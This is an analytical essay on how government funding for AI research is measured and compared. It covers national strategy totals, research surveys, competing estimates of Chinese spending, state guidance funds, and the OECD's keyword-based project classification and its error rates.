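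For Germany and France, the best-known AI numbers come from national strategies. In its AI strategy of November 2018, the German government said it intended to provide around €3 billion by 2025, starting with €500 million for 2019 and the following years. It raised the total to €5 billion in 2020. The strategy included university posts and research centres, but also help for companies and the use of AI in public administration. Dividing €5 billion by seven years gives about €714 million a year, but this figure includes spending on things other than research, and the government never promised to spend the money evenly.

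President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2018 that France would spend €1.5 billion on AI by 2022. That November, the French government put the research part at €665 million, or 44% of the total. The smaller figure is a far better starting point for comparing research spending, although it covers planned spending. Using the full €1.5 billion would overstate planned research spending by a factor of more than two.

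Tracing a strategy's money to research requires a budget marker that identifies the money, a list of the programmes or awards it paid for, and accounts showing what each received. An auditor would also want to know what each ministry was spending on AI before the strategy, since a ministry can move an existing programme under a new heading without spending anything extra. The headline totals include none of this information. In scope, they are closer to South Korea's 9.9 trillion won for all AI projects than to its 2.3 trillion won for AI research, and they cover several years, while the Korean figures cover one.

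### Surveys that ask about AI

An alternative is to ask the people who do the research, and some Nordic research surveys have included questions on AI. This avoids relying on vague strategy totals or guessing from abstracts which projects involve AI. Respondents still have to decide what counts as AI, but they know their own projects.

Research surveys are hard to use for comparing government spending because they usually go to the organisations that carry out the work, whoever pays for it. A company's answer will include research funded from its own sales, and a university's may include grants from charities or foreign funders. Government money can easily be a small part of the total.

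A government can fund much more research than it performs. In 2013 the UK government funded £9.8 billion of research, but its own departments and research councils performed only £2.3 billion, according to the ONS. Most of the rest went to universities, companies and other outside bodies. A survey of government laboratories would have missed that money, and a survey of companies and universities would have counted it together with money from other sources.

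Measuring public spending on AI research requires asking about both AI and the source of the money, then linking the answers. In its survey of business research, ONS asks larger research performers how much of their research the UK government funded and what types of product it was for, but not how much of it was on AI. With one more question, ONS could estimate how much government money pays for AI research in British companies. A national figure would also require asking universities and public laboratories the same question.

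## Estimating Chinese government spending

China, like the United Kingdom, publishes what its government spends on science but not how much of it goes to AI. Foreign analysts have tried to estimate the AI share from budget totals and grant records. Their estimates for 2018 range from $138 million to $8.4 billion, and the figures cited for later years are far larger. Much of this range comes from differences in what the estimates count, though China also leaves much undisclosed.

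### What the finance ministry publishes

China's Ministry of Finance reports what central and local governments spend on "science and technology". *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the 2018 total as 832.7 billion yuan, or $120.7 billion.

Besides research, the heading has separate lines for administration, popular science, exchanges and support services, among other things. Three lines correspond roughly to the kinds of research in the Frascati Manual: 64.9 billion yuan for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research and 196.0 billion for what Acharya and Arnold take to be experimental development. They total 436.7 billion yuan, or $63.3 billion.

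The ministry may draw these boundaries differently from the OECD, but the total looks plausible. The ministry's three lines added up to 396 billion yuan in 2017. For the same year, China's National Bureau of Statistics, whose data the OECD uses, counted 349 billion yuan of government research money.

The ministry gives no figure for AI, and China does not publish a budget for military research. The ministry assigns 523.9 billion of the 832.7 billion yuan to named budget lines and does not explain the other 308.8 billion, some of which may be for defence.

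### Which programmes publish their projects

In 2014 the Chinese government began merging hundreds of overlapping research programmes into five. Applicants compete openly for the money, so records should exist, but Colvin and colleagues found that the records vary widely in quality.

| Programme | What it pays for | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) | Mostly basic research | Title, amount, recipient and subject code of each award | Abstracts, except through a commercial database |
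| National Key R&D Programs | Applied projects with technical targets | Project descriptions, recipients and award sizes | Clear information on who sponsors each programme, and recipients' matching funds |
| Megaprojects | A few large technological goals | Guides for some projects, including one on AI | Amounts for each award, and most of the guides |
| Bases and Talents | Laboratories and recruitment | Scattered records | How the money is divided |
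| Guidance funds | Stakes in companies | Announced targets and some investments | Full data on capital raised and spent |

Only the NSFC and the Key R&D Programs publish enough information to review all their projects. They account for about 10% of the roughly $60 billion that central and local governments spent on civilian research in 2018. Much of the rest probably reaches universities and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as stable block funding.

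### CSET's estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold used the open programmes as proxies for the rest. They estimated the AI share of one programme for each type of research, then multiplied that share by the ministry's total for that type.

Acharya and Arnold based their estimate for basic research on the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the largest Chinese funder of such work. They searched Dimensions, a commercial database of grants, for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search found 1,268 NSFC grants that started in 2018, worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the NSFC money in the database. AI made up 1.2% of the NSFC's main grant programme by its own breakdown, or 3.2% with automation included. They settled on a range of 1% to 3%.

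For applied research and development they chose the Key R&D Programs. They went through 40 calls for proposals from October 2018 to August 2019, which offered 13.6 billion yuan for 594 sub-projects, and applied two tests:

- The strict test required the description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a related technique such as data mining. It found 22 sub-projects.
- The generous test also accepted words such as "smart", "robot" and "autonomous", even if they appeared only in the description of the parent programme. It found 85.

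The calls gave no amounts for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that all sub-projects in a programme received the same amount. This put AI at 3% of the money under the strict test and 13% under the generous one. They cut the upper figure to 10%, partly because many of the sub-projects that passed only the generous test concerned robots or "smart" infrastructure, where most of the money might go to hardware.

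| Type of research | Ministry total (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | AI spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 |
| All civilian | 436.7 | 2.7–8.9% (implied) | 11.7–39 | 1.7–5.7 |

Acharya and Arnold ask readers to take only a rough order of magnitude from these numbers.

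### Testing the civilian estimate

The estimate of AI's share of basic research is fairly solid because it requires only modest extrapolation. The NSFC distributed between 40% and 47% of what the ministry counts as basic research. As a check, Acharya and Arnold searched Chinese academic articles from 2018 and found AI keywords in 3.2% of them. Basic research hardly affects the result, however. Doubling the upper estimate of AI's share to 6% would raise the top of the civilian range from 39 to 41 billion yuan.

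About 95% of the estimate comes from applied research and development, where the evidence is much thinner. The funding calls offered less than 4% of the spending to which Acharya and Arnold applied the AI share. Many were published after 2018, and they show what the government offered, which may differ from what it paid. The lower bound depends on 22 short descriptions.

It's also unclear whether the Key R&D Programs resemble the other 96%. They pursue national priorities, so they may contain more AI than the average provincial research budget. But many Chinese cities were announcing AI plans at the time, and some may have put a larger share of their own research money into AI than the central government did. In one rough check, Acharya and Arnold found AI keywords in the names or descriptions of fewer than 10% of 230 State Key Laboratories, which is consistent with their range but doesn't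 narrow it.

The estimate is more useful as an upper limit. To reach $20 billion in 2018, civilian AI research would have needed nearly a third of all the research spending the ministry itemised, which also covered medicine, energy, agriculture and every other field. Acharya and Arnold were answering claims of that size. In 2018 the US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson put China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that the money was public or for research, but commentators compared it with the Pentagon's AI research budget. The $70 billion is more than the $63.3 billion the Chinese government reported for research on all subjects in 2018.

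Acharya and Arnold conclude that China was probably not "dramatically outspending" the US government. This seems right as an order-of-magnitude comparison. US civilian agencies requested $973.5 million for AI research for fiscal 2020, and the Chinese range starts at $1.7 billion, but a closer comparison would be misleading because the figures measure different things. The Chinese estimate includes local governments and counts the full funding of a robotics project that passes the keyword test, while the US agencies report only the AI part of such a project.

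### The military part

Acharya and Arnold's figure for defence is much weaker, as they acknowledge. They treat all of the 308.8 billion yuan that the ministry does not explain as military, which they consider highly unlikely. They then assume that 60% of it is research, a share taken from Yutao Sun and Cong Cao's study of central government spending in 2011. With no data on how much of its research budget the military spends on AI, they assume between 1% and 10%, similar to the range they use for civilian agencies. These assumptions give $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for military AI research, and raise the total for all AI research to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion.

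Actual spending could be below the low figure, because that figure also treats the whole 308.8 billion yuan as military. Local governments seem to have spent most of that money. Acharya and Arnold give 88 billion yuan as the central part and 300 billion as the local part, but these add up to 388 billion, not 308.8 billion. If the central figure is right, the local part should be about 221 billion.

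They include the local money because the total without it is 88 billion yuan, less than the 106 billion Sun and Cao found for 2011, and they doubt that military research has shrunk. That doubt is reasonable, but it does not show that provinces and cities pay for two thirds of military research. If only the central money is military, the same assumptions give between $80 million and $770 million for AI.

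The high figure may not be a maximum either, because the calculation covers only what the ministry classifies as science and technology, and the armed forces may pay for some research from the defence budget. Readers who need a number can use the civilian range and treat defence spending as unknown.

### STPI's count of three programmes

In February 2020 Colvin and colleagues at the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, published a much smaller figure. They applied the definition of the AI area in the US budget tables to three Chinese programmes and did not try to estimate a national total.

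They found $138 million in spending for 2018. They then listed the totals that Acharya and Arnold's less restrictive counts would give for the same programmes, without extrapolating to the rest of the budget.

| Programme | Colvin and colleagues ($ million) | Acharya and Arnold's counts ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| NSFC | 32 | 18–54 |
| Key R&D Programs | 24 | 62–267 |
| AI megaproject | 82 | 131 |
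| Total | 138 | 211–452 |

The two teams' estimates for the NSFC roughly agree. Colvin and colleagues counted awards under five of its subject codes, including machine learning and natural language processing. These awards totaled 210 million yuan, or 1% of the money the team examined.

Most of the difference at the upper end comes from the Key R&D Programs. Colvin and colleagues collected 1,216 awards worth 22 billion yuan, about 60% more money than Acharya and Arnold had covered. A keyword search found 61 projects that might involve AI. The team compared their descriptions with the US budget categories and put only 11, worth 162 million yuan, in the AI area. Another 33 belonged under headings such as robotics, networking or data management. Many projects that used the words "artificial intelligence" had little or nothing to do with it.

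The drop to 0.7% came from sorting the projects by their main subject, not from the larger sample. Both teams' keyword searches found about the same share. The 11 AI projects and the 33 under other headings were together worth about 770 million yuan, or 3.5% of the money, close to the 3% that Acharya and Arnold got from their strict test.

The megaproject, called New Generation of Artificial Intelligence, had a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Colvin and colleagues judged that ten of the tasks were AI under the US definition, while others concerned robots, sensors or cooperation between people and machines. The government had named the recipients but not the amounts, so the team assumed that each task would get an equal share. (The two teams also used slightly different exchange rates, which is why the full budget is $126 million in Acharya and Arnold's paper.)

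Colvin and colleagues originally planned to count any self-described AI project, because they knew of no US government definition precise enough to apply. They switched to NITRD's definitions after NITRD published them along with its AI figures. Under the original plan, their total would probably have been closer to Acharya and Arnold's.

Their version of the US definition is arguably too strict about medicine. They excluded health care uses of AI on the ground that other budget categories cover them, but health is not one of those categories, and the National Institutes of Health accounted for nearly a third of the AI area in fiscal 2020. Counting the health projects they found in the Key R&D Programs would add about $11 million to the estimate for China.

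### Why $138 million is not a national total

Colvin and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, but it is one only for the three programmes. It leaves out AI work inside projects that are mainly about something else. Such work added 49% to the AI area in the US request for 2020. The figure also leaves out about 30% of the NSFC's direct project funding and any matching money from recipients, some of which are public bodies. Outside the three programmes, it omits local governments' own schemes, stable funding for institutes and all defence spending.

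The $138 million estimate may be too high even as a minimum, because $82 million of it is the AI megaproject's budget for projects lasting three to five years. The NSFC and the Key R&D Programs also make multi-year awards, but they make new ones every year, so one year's awards are a fair guide to one year's spending. The megaproject, however, was only starting in 2018. Spread over three to five years, its budget is between $16 million and $27 million a year, which reduces the total for the three programmes to around $75 million or $80 million.

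The US request for the AI area in fiscal 2020 was $654.4 million, nearly five times the Chinese figure. This ratio does not show which government spent more, because the US figure covers every civilian agency that reports, while the Chinese figure covers only three programmes.

Comparing individual agencies is also hard. A US National Science Foundation grant can pay up to two months of a senior researcher's salary, while an NSFC grant cannot pay any. The same project therefore needs a smaller grant in China, and the employer covers the difference with money that does not appear in grant records.

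Colvin and colleagues decided that no credible national estimate was possible. They doubted that anyone could examine the remaining 90% of civilian research in similar detail, since the programmes they had studied were among the most transparent and still had large gaps. They also pointed out that both teams had picked programmes known to fund AI, so the AI shares might not hold for other programmes.

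A simple calculation supports them. Using their AI shares, 1% for the NSFC and 0.7% for the Key R&D Programs, in Acharya and Arnold's method gives about $0.5 billion for all civilian AI research in 2018. This is less than a third of Acharya and Arnold's lower bound and about a twelfth of their upper bound. Both estimates use the same ministry totals, so the difference comes almost entirely from what counts as AI.

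STPI's objection is therefore valid against any specific estimate of Chinese spending. It is weaker against the upper limit, because a stricter definition of AI can only lower the estimate, and even a broad definition put civilian spending well below $10 billion.

### Guidance funds

The largest figures cited in public debate about Chinese government spending come from government guidance funds. A central or local government puts some capital into a fund and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to add more. The fund then buys stakes in companies, either directly or through other funds. The government often caps its own share of the profits to attract other investors.

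This is state support for industry, not research spending, though it may well matter more to Chinese AI than research grants do. A company can use the money for marketing or cleaning as well as for research, as Colvin and colleagues note, and outsiders cannot tell how it was divided. The OECD's rules for public research budgets also exclude purchases of shares. Acharya and Arnold add that a fair comparison would have to include equity investment in American AI companies, which they expect would favour the United States.

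It is also hard to say how much of a fund is public money. Acharya and Arnold describe a small government contribution that attracts much more money from others. Colvin and colleagues put the central government's share at between 20% and 100% in the funds it runs itself. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the government as supplying most of the money, and state-owned companies and banks as supplying much of the rest.

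Announced sizes are a poor guide to what the funds invest. According to CSET, officials had set up 2,107 funds by 2022 with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, but the funds had raised only $940 billion. Figures for money raised can also be too high. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives a total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) through 2024, but explains that this is committed capital, measured by what each fund has registered, and that it includes infrastructure partnerships. Most funds take up to ten years to invest their money.

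Despite these differences, people compared the funds with research budgets. CSET recounts that Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared Shanghai's planned $15 billion over ten years with $2 billion over five years at DARPA. He warned that a Chinese provincial government might outspend the US federal government, but the Shanghai fund opened with a tenth of its target.

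Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate how much the funds invested in AI in 2018. They listed 48 funds with an interest in AI or other strategic technologies and a combined fundraising target of $628 billion. They assumed that the funds had raised a third of this and invested a fifth of that in 2018, or about $40 billion. If 5% to 20% of that went to AI, the total was $2 billion to $8 billion. They chose generous assumptions and suspected that the true figure was lower.

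Colvin and colleagues instead started from total venture capital investment in Chinese AI companies, which commercial databases put at about $6 billion in 2018. The guidance funds' investments are part of that total, so they could not have exceeded it. This would rule out the top of Acharya and Arnold's range if the databases record most deals.

### The $184 billion from state funds

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, gives a much larger figure for China, an estimated $184 billion that guidance funds put into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The report puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but says that private figures "likely understate" China's total because they leave out the guidance funds.

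The number comes from a study by Beraja and colleagues of how Chinese state funds choose companies. They combined two investment databases with China's company register and traced the money through up to four layers of funds to the operating companies that received it. They needed to do this because 73% of the money passes through other funds first. They found more than 20,000 transactions that invested in 9,623 AI firms.

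The team identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in the register for keywords, including "machine learning" and "computer vision" but also "big data", "automation" and "robotics". The search found 1.4 million firms. A factory-equipment maker with "automation" in its description would count, and so would everything a state fund had invested in it.

A broad definition probably explains why the figure is hard to reconcile with the 2018 estimates. The $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year over 24 years, but the investments grew steadily from 2015. If nearly all of them date from 2015 or later, the average is around $20 billion a year, more than three times what Colvin and colleagues took to be all the venture capital going to Chinese AI companies in 2018.

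A smaller problem is that it is unclear which total the $184 billion is a share of. Beraja and colleagues describe $912 billion in one place as the amount that state funds invested and in another as the funds' capital. They also say that 23% of the amount invested went to AI firms. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by SCCEI, Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy, applies this share to the $912 billion, which would give $210 billion. The difference may arise because Beraja and colleagues could trace only a little more than 90% of the money to companies, and 23% of the traceable part is close to $184 billion.

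The AI Index sensibly uses the number to supplement its figure for private investment. Quartz (2026) left out the AI Index's qualifier "likely" when it reported that the American lead in private investment "significantly understates" Chinese spending. A reader could also easily miss that the two figures cover different periods, one year and 24 years. Neither figure measures spending on public research. The AI Index tracks public spending on AI through contracts and grants for the United States and several European countries, but not for China.

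Beraja and colleagues cite the CSET estimate for the statement that the Chinese government invested "up to US$10 billion" in AI research in 2018. Acharya and Arnold, who made the estimate, concluded that the government spent a few billion dollars and thought it could have spent closer to $10 billion at most.

### The funds of 2025

China has since created national funds that are easy to misread in the same way, including two that Wang describes. In January 2025, two ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for young companies across the AI supply chain, from computing to self-driving vehicles. Less than a year later, the government launched a national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), which invests in fields including AI, chips, quantum technology and biomedicine.

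The venture capital fund is meant to attract a trillion yuan of regional and private money over its lifetime. That was worth about $138 billion, so it seems to be the source of the "$138 billion state VC fund" that Stanford HAI lists under March 2025 in the AI Index's timeline. If so, the listed figure is ten times the size of the fund that the government launched. The fund also covers many technologies besides AI and has no separable research component.

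### The $56 billion forecast for 2025

In 2025 several outlets reported that the Chinese government would put up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) into AI that year. They took the figure from a South China Morning Post report on a forecast by Bank of America analysts. The analysts expected total capital expenditure on AI in China to reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan, up to 48% more than in 2024 (Fintech News Hong Kong, 2025). They expected the public sector to contribute up to 400 billion yuan of this (Tech Wire Asia, 2025).

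Most of the total was for data centres and energy infrastructure, according to KrASIA's *China's AI spending could hit RMB 700 billion* (2025). A data centre can support research, but under US rules, for example, a building counts as research spending only if a research programme needs it. A data centre that runs chatbots for paying customers would not qualify.

The size of the 400 billion yuan figure also suggests that most of it is not research spending. China's 2025 budget for all science and technology was 1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). If the 400 billion yuan were research money from that budget, AI would account for about a third of the total.

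The split between government and company spending is also uncertain. China Banking News cites researchers at Renmin University who expected large technology companies and the three main telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. If both this figure and the Bank of America total are right, at most 210 billion yuan is left for the government. The two groups may have defined AI investment differently. They may also have classified the telecoms operators differently, since these are state-owned companies.

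### Bringing the 2018 estimate up to date

The simplest way to update Acharya and Arnold's civilian range is to scale it with the science and technology budget. That total grew by about half between 2018 and the 2025 budget, which would raise the range from 11.7–39 billion yuan to roughly 17–58 billion.

Scaling the original range by budget totals would assume that AI takes the same share of research as in 2018, which is very unlikely. Acharya and Arnold found that the NSFC's spending on AI-related grants had already doubled between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. If the original range was right, the scaled figure is therefore probably too low, and budget totals alone give no good way to tell by how much.

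The NSFC's budget has continued to grow, and its main science fund is to receive 41.86 billion yuan ($6.15 billion) in 2026, 6.09% more than in 2025, according to CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026). To find out how much of this goes to AI, researchers would have to reclassify the individual awards, using a definition that also works for grants in other countries.

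## The OECD's project-level database

The OECD has been building its Fundstat database for this kind of reclassification, although China is not in it. The database collects data on individual awards from public funding bodies, and analysts classify the awards by their descriptions. A country's AI funding can therefore be estimated without a budget line or survey question for AI, as long as its records include a readable description and an amount for each award.

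GBARD classifies spending by the government's intended purpose, while Fundstat uses researchers' descriptions of their proposed work. The two can differ a lot for AI, because a general science grant or a health programme may fund AI work that the government didn't specifically request.

The OECD tried the idea on AI first. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) searched 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union. They counted a project as AI-related if it helped create AI tools or used existing ones to contribute something new to another field, such as medicine. Their figures are therefore closer in scope to the wider US total, which includes AI work filed under other areas, than to the US "AI area" alone.

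The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a summary of the study, explains why a survey might not have worked as well. By the time statisticians have drafted, tested and sent out a survey, the field may have moved on and left the definition out of date. Keyword lists age too, but analysts can update a list and run it again on old records, while they can't easily go back and ask a laboratory a new question about 2008.

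### Building the list of terms

The team built its list in six steps:

1. They merged two existing lists of AI terms. One came from the Medical Subject Headings, a set of keywords from NIH, and the other from an academic paper on the subject.
2. They turned each term into a vector with word2vec, a model that learns from a large body of text which words tend to have the same neighbours.
3. They did the same for every word in a collection of AI journals and shortlisted the words whose vectors were close to those of the terms on the list.
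4. They removed terms that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with the text of the funding databases, which can turn up terms that applicants use and journal authors don't.
6. They divided the final list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which have other meanings as well.

UKRI's classifier also uses vectors, but it compares the vector of a whole award with that of a theme. The OECD study uses vectors only to help build its word list, then selects projects by searching for those words. Anyone who doubts that a project belongs in the total can therefore look up the word that matched.

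Pruning the list of terms is the weak point because it depends on judgment. Word2vec finds words that appear in similar contexts to AI terms, but these need not be AI terms. "Regression", for example, appears in many of the same sentences as "machine learning", though statisticians used it long before anyone spoke of AI. Someone has to decide whether to keep such words, and a more lenient team would get a larger total from the same records.

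### The rule, applied to two abstracts

A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms. "Machine learning" and "computer vision" are core terms. "Neural network" is non-core because it can also mean a group of nerve cells.

Here are two invented abstracts:

> **A.** We will map a neural network in the zebrafish spinal cord that controls swimming, and record how it recovers after an injury.

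> **B.** We will follow 2,000 patients for five years after hip surgery. In the final year we will use machine learning to look for early signs of complications.

Abstract A has one non-core term and no core term, so the project is correctly left out. Abstract B has a core term, so the project counts, which is defensible because the definition includes new uses of AI in medicine. But the AI total then includes the cost of the whole five-year study, even though most of that money pays for following patients.

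Small changes in wording can reverse both results. Suppose "pattern recognition" is also on the non-core list. If the zebrafish team adds a sentence about pattern recognition receptors, proteins that help immune cells detect damage, its abstract has two non-core terms and the project counts as AI research. If the hip surgeons describe the same research using "software that learns from patient records" instead of "machine learning", their project no longer counts.

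### Running the code on records that agencies cannot share

Some funders hold records that they are not free to publish. The OECD sends these funders a script, which their staff run on their own computers. The staff send back results such as the number of projects that contain the key terms, but not the project abstracts. The OECD had already used this approach in microBeRD, a project on confidential company data held by national statistical offices.

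In principle, this could extend the count to funders that publish nothing, including defence ministries, if they agreed to take part. But it also makes errors harder to find, because the OECD cannot read the abstracts behind such a count. Only the funder can check whether zebrafish projects were wrongly counted as AI. The same script can also produce different results for agencies that fund the same work. If one agency's file has full abstracts and another's has mostly titles, the script will find fewer AI projects in the second file.

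### What the 2021 study found

The 13 sources are mostly research councils and grant programmes. Nine of them had data covering the same, reasonably long period.

| Country or body | Sources with steadier data | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Research Council | |
| Canada | Institutes of Health Research | Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council |
| France | National Research Agency | |
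| Japan | KAKEN, a database of research grants | Agency for Medical Research and Development |
| Netherlands | | Dutch Research Council |
| Spain | | National research plan |
| United Kingdom | Research councils; Innovate UK | |
| United States | NIH; National Science Foundation (NSF) | |
| European Union | Programmes in the CORDIS database | |

Across all 13 sources, AI-related funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019, about 17 times as much. Part of this growth comes from sources whose data start later, so the nine steadier sources are a better guide. Their AI funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15% a year. The study converted the amounts to US dollars but did not adjust them for inflation, according to Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021), so real growth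 was slower.

Figures for a single year can mislead. EU funding for AI doubled between 2018 and 2019, and cuts in EU funds explain a fall in the total in 2006 and 2007. The EU was then moving from one multi-year research programme to the next, so the fall may have been due more to the timing of awards than to a loss of interest in AI. A comparison between the EU and the United States could look quite different in 2018 and 2019.

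By 2019 the EU was the largest of the 13 sources, closely followed by NIH and NSF. As a share of each agency's total funding, AI funding is highest at NSF, the UK research councils, the Dutch Research Council and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation, at between 10% and 15%. These shares partly reflect each agency's purpose. NSF supports computer science and NIH supports health research, so a lower share at NIH wouldn't mean that it was slow to adopt AI.

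The agencies also fund different kinds of AI projects. The team sorted the projects into 21 topics using topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. Six of the 13 sources mostly funded fields or techniques of AI, such as computer vision. The others tended to fund applications of AI in medicine or other areas.

According to the OECD's summary, NIH and NSF in the US provided more than three quarters of all the AI funding found over the whole period. But ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank in Washington, gives the study's totals for the two agencies together as $100 million in 2001 and $1.6 billion in 2019, slightly under half of the 13-source total in each year. Both can be true only if the agencies' share was much higher in the years between, and the three-quarters figure would be misleading as a description of 2019.

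The OECD's totals are also much higher than the official American ones. For fiscal 2020, NIH and NSF together requested $690.1 million for AI under the NITRD definitions, including AI work in other areas. The OECD's $1.6 billion for 2019 is 2.3 times that. Some of the gap may come from comparing awards with a budget request, but much of it is probably because the OECD counts whole projects, while US agencies are supposed to report only the AI part. A Fundstat figure for Britain or Japan should therefore be compared with the Fundstat figure for the United States, not NITRD's.

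### How errors change the total

The OECD's summary gives neither the recall of the keyword rule nor its false-positive rate. Both matter, and a short formula shows how.

Suppose a database has *N* projects and the true share of AI projects is *t*. There are then *tN* AI projects and (1 − *t*)*N* others. A method with recall *r* finds *rtN* of the AI projects. If its false-positive rate is *f*, it also picks up *f*(1 − *t*)*N* of the others. Adding these and dividing by *N* gives the measured share, *m*:

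*m* = *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*)

The measured share equals recall times the true share, plus the false-positive rate times the rest. The formula works for the share of projects, and also for the share of money if both rates are weighted by award size.

Suppose a funder devotes 10% of its projects to AI, and a keyword rule has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The rule correctly identifies AI projects amounting to 8% of the portfolio and wrongly adds 3% of the remaining 90%, which is 2.7%. The measured share of 10.7% is close to the true 10%, even though about a quarter of the counted projects have nothing to do with AI and a fifth of the real AI projects are missing.

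The two errors nearly cancel here because of where the true share happens to be. With the same rule, other shares come out differently:

| True AI share | AI projects found | Others wrongly counted | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 18.4% |

If AI's true share grew tenfold, from 1% to 10%, the measured share would grow less than threefold. A rule with constant error rates also makes countries look more alike than they are, because the gap between any two measured shares is only *r* − *f* times the true gap, but it keeps the countries in the right order. If recall is lower in one country, say because its abstracts are shorter, even the order may be wrong.

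False positives do the most harm when a topic is rare, as the 1% row shows. For example, Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 notices in which US civilian agencies invited applications for grants. AI keywords matched 633 of them, and 407 remained after the researchers read the matches and removed irrelevant ones, such as those where "machine learning" appeared only in a boilerplate appendix. More than a third of the matches were wrong, which inflated the count by more than half. Yet the 226 wrong matches were only about 0.6% of all the notices that had nothing to do with AI, assuming that the search missed few relevant ones.

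The OECD's rule may do better than this, since it requires a second term when the first is ambiguous and abstracts contain less boilerplate than grant notices. The study's own results also limit how common false positives could have been at NSF. According to ITIF, AI's share of NSF funding was 1.1% in 2001. Even if all of that was misclassified, the false-positive rate that year was only about 1%. If the rate was similar in 2019, false positives explain only about one percentage point of the 14.5% that the study measured, and most of the growth at NSF is real.

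Solving the formula for the true share gives (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). For NSF in 2019, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share would be 17.1% if recall was 80% and 14.4% if it was 95%. So the bigger unknown at NSF is how many AI projects the rule missed. The main doubt about this calculation is whether the false-positive rate stayed the same, because scientists in other fields have more reason to mention machine learning in an abstract than they had in 2001, even when it plays hardly any part in the project.

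### Four ways of counting at one agency

NIH is a good place to see how much the choice of method matters, because several teams have counted its AI research.

Le, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023*, used the category for AI and machine learning that NIH introduced in fiscal 2019. They included indirect and supplemental costs, so their totals are higher than those NIH publishes. Eweje, Byun and colleagues (2022), in *Translatability Analysis of National Institutes of Health–Funded Biomedical Research*, searched NIH's award database for AI terms, leaving out training awards, in-house research and the parts of larger awards that have their own records. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI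 language model, the descriptions of 58,746 projects and told it to accept only those in which AI played a substantive role.

| Method | Fiscal year | NIH funding for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's budget request under NITRD definitions | 2020 | $0.2 billion |
| NIH's own AI category (Le and colleagues) | 2019 | $0.6 billion |
| Keyword search (Eweje and colleagues) | 2020 | $1.43 billion |
| NIH's own AI category (Le and colleagues) | 2023 | $2.3 billion |
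| Language model (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 2025 | About $6.3 billion |

(The last amount is the 9,363 projects that the model accepted multiplied by their average award of $675,129.)

For 2020, the keyword search found seven times the amount in the budget request. If spending in NIH's own category grew at a steady rate between 2019 and 2023, it was about $0.84 billion in 2020. The keyword search found 70% more than that, even though it left out whole types of award.

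The language model's total is so high that growth alone is unlikely to explain it. NIH's own category grew by about 40% a year between 2019 and 2023, and two more years at that rate would have brought it to $4.5 billion in 2025. Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that simple keyword matching is unreliable in medicine, where an abstract may mix the vocabulary of AI with that of statistics and bioinformatics. This is a fair criticism of the OECD's rule, but their model may have misclassified some projects for the same reason. Its descriptions of AI projects repeatedly include phrases such as "computational modeling" and "bioinformatics for gene expression analysis", which often involve no AI. A language model is far better than a word search at distinguishing a zebrafish from a computer program, but it still needs a definition of "substantive", and someone has to check its answers against a sample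 that people have labelled.

Even such a sample would not resolve every case, because people can disagree about the labels. To train a classifier, the Research Council of Norway had case officers label 559 projects by their effect on the climate and environment. According to the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* (2025), two officers strongly disagreed about at least one category in roughly 20% of the projects. AI may be easier to recognise than environmental harm, but a panel would probably disagree about abstract B too.

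The Norwegian council then tuned its classifier so that missed projects and wrongly included ones would balance out. This is sensible for a national total, but the errors cancel only while AI's true share stays about the same. A classifier balanced for AI in 2019 would no longer be balanced after several years of rapid growth.

### What the database leaves out

The 2021 study covered only part of what governments fund, and even a perfect classifier would miss research without an award record. The study left out Germany, South Korea and China. For the United States, it included NIH and NSF but not the Department of Energy or the Defense Department. NIH and NSF made up 71% of civilian AI research in the US budget request for fiscal 2020. If Michael Kratsios's figure of nearly $1 billion for defence AI, some of it for deployment, were added to the total, their share would fall to a little over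 a third.

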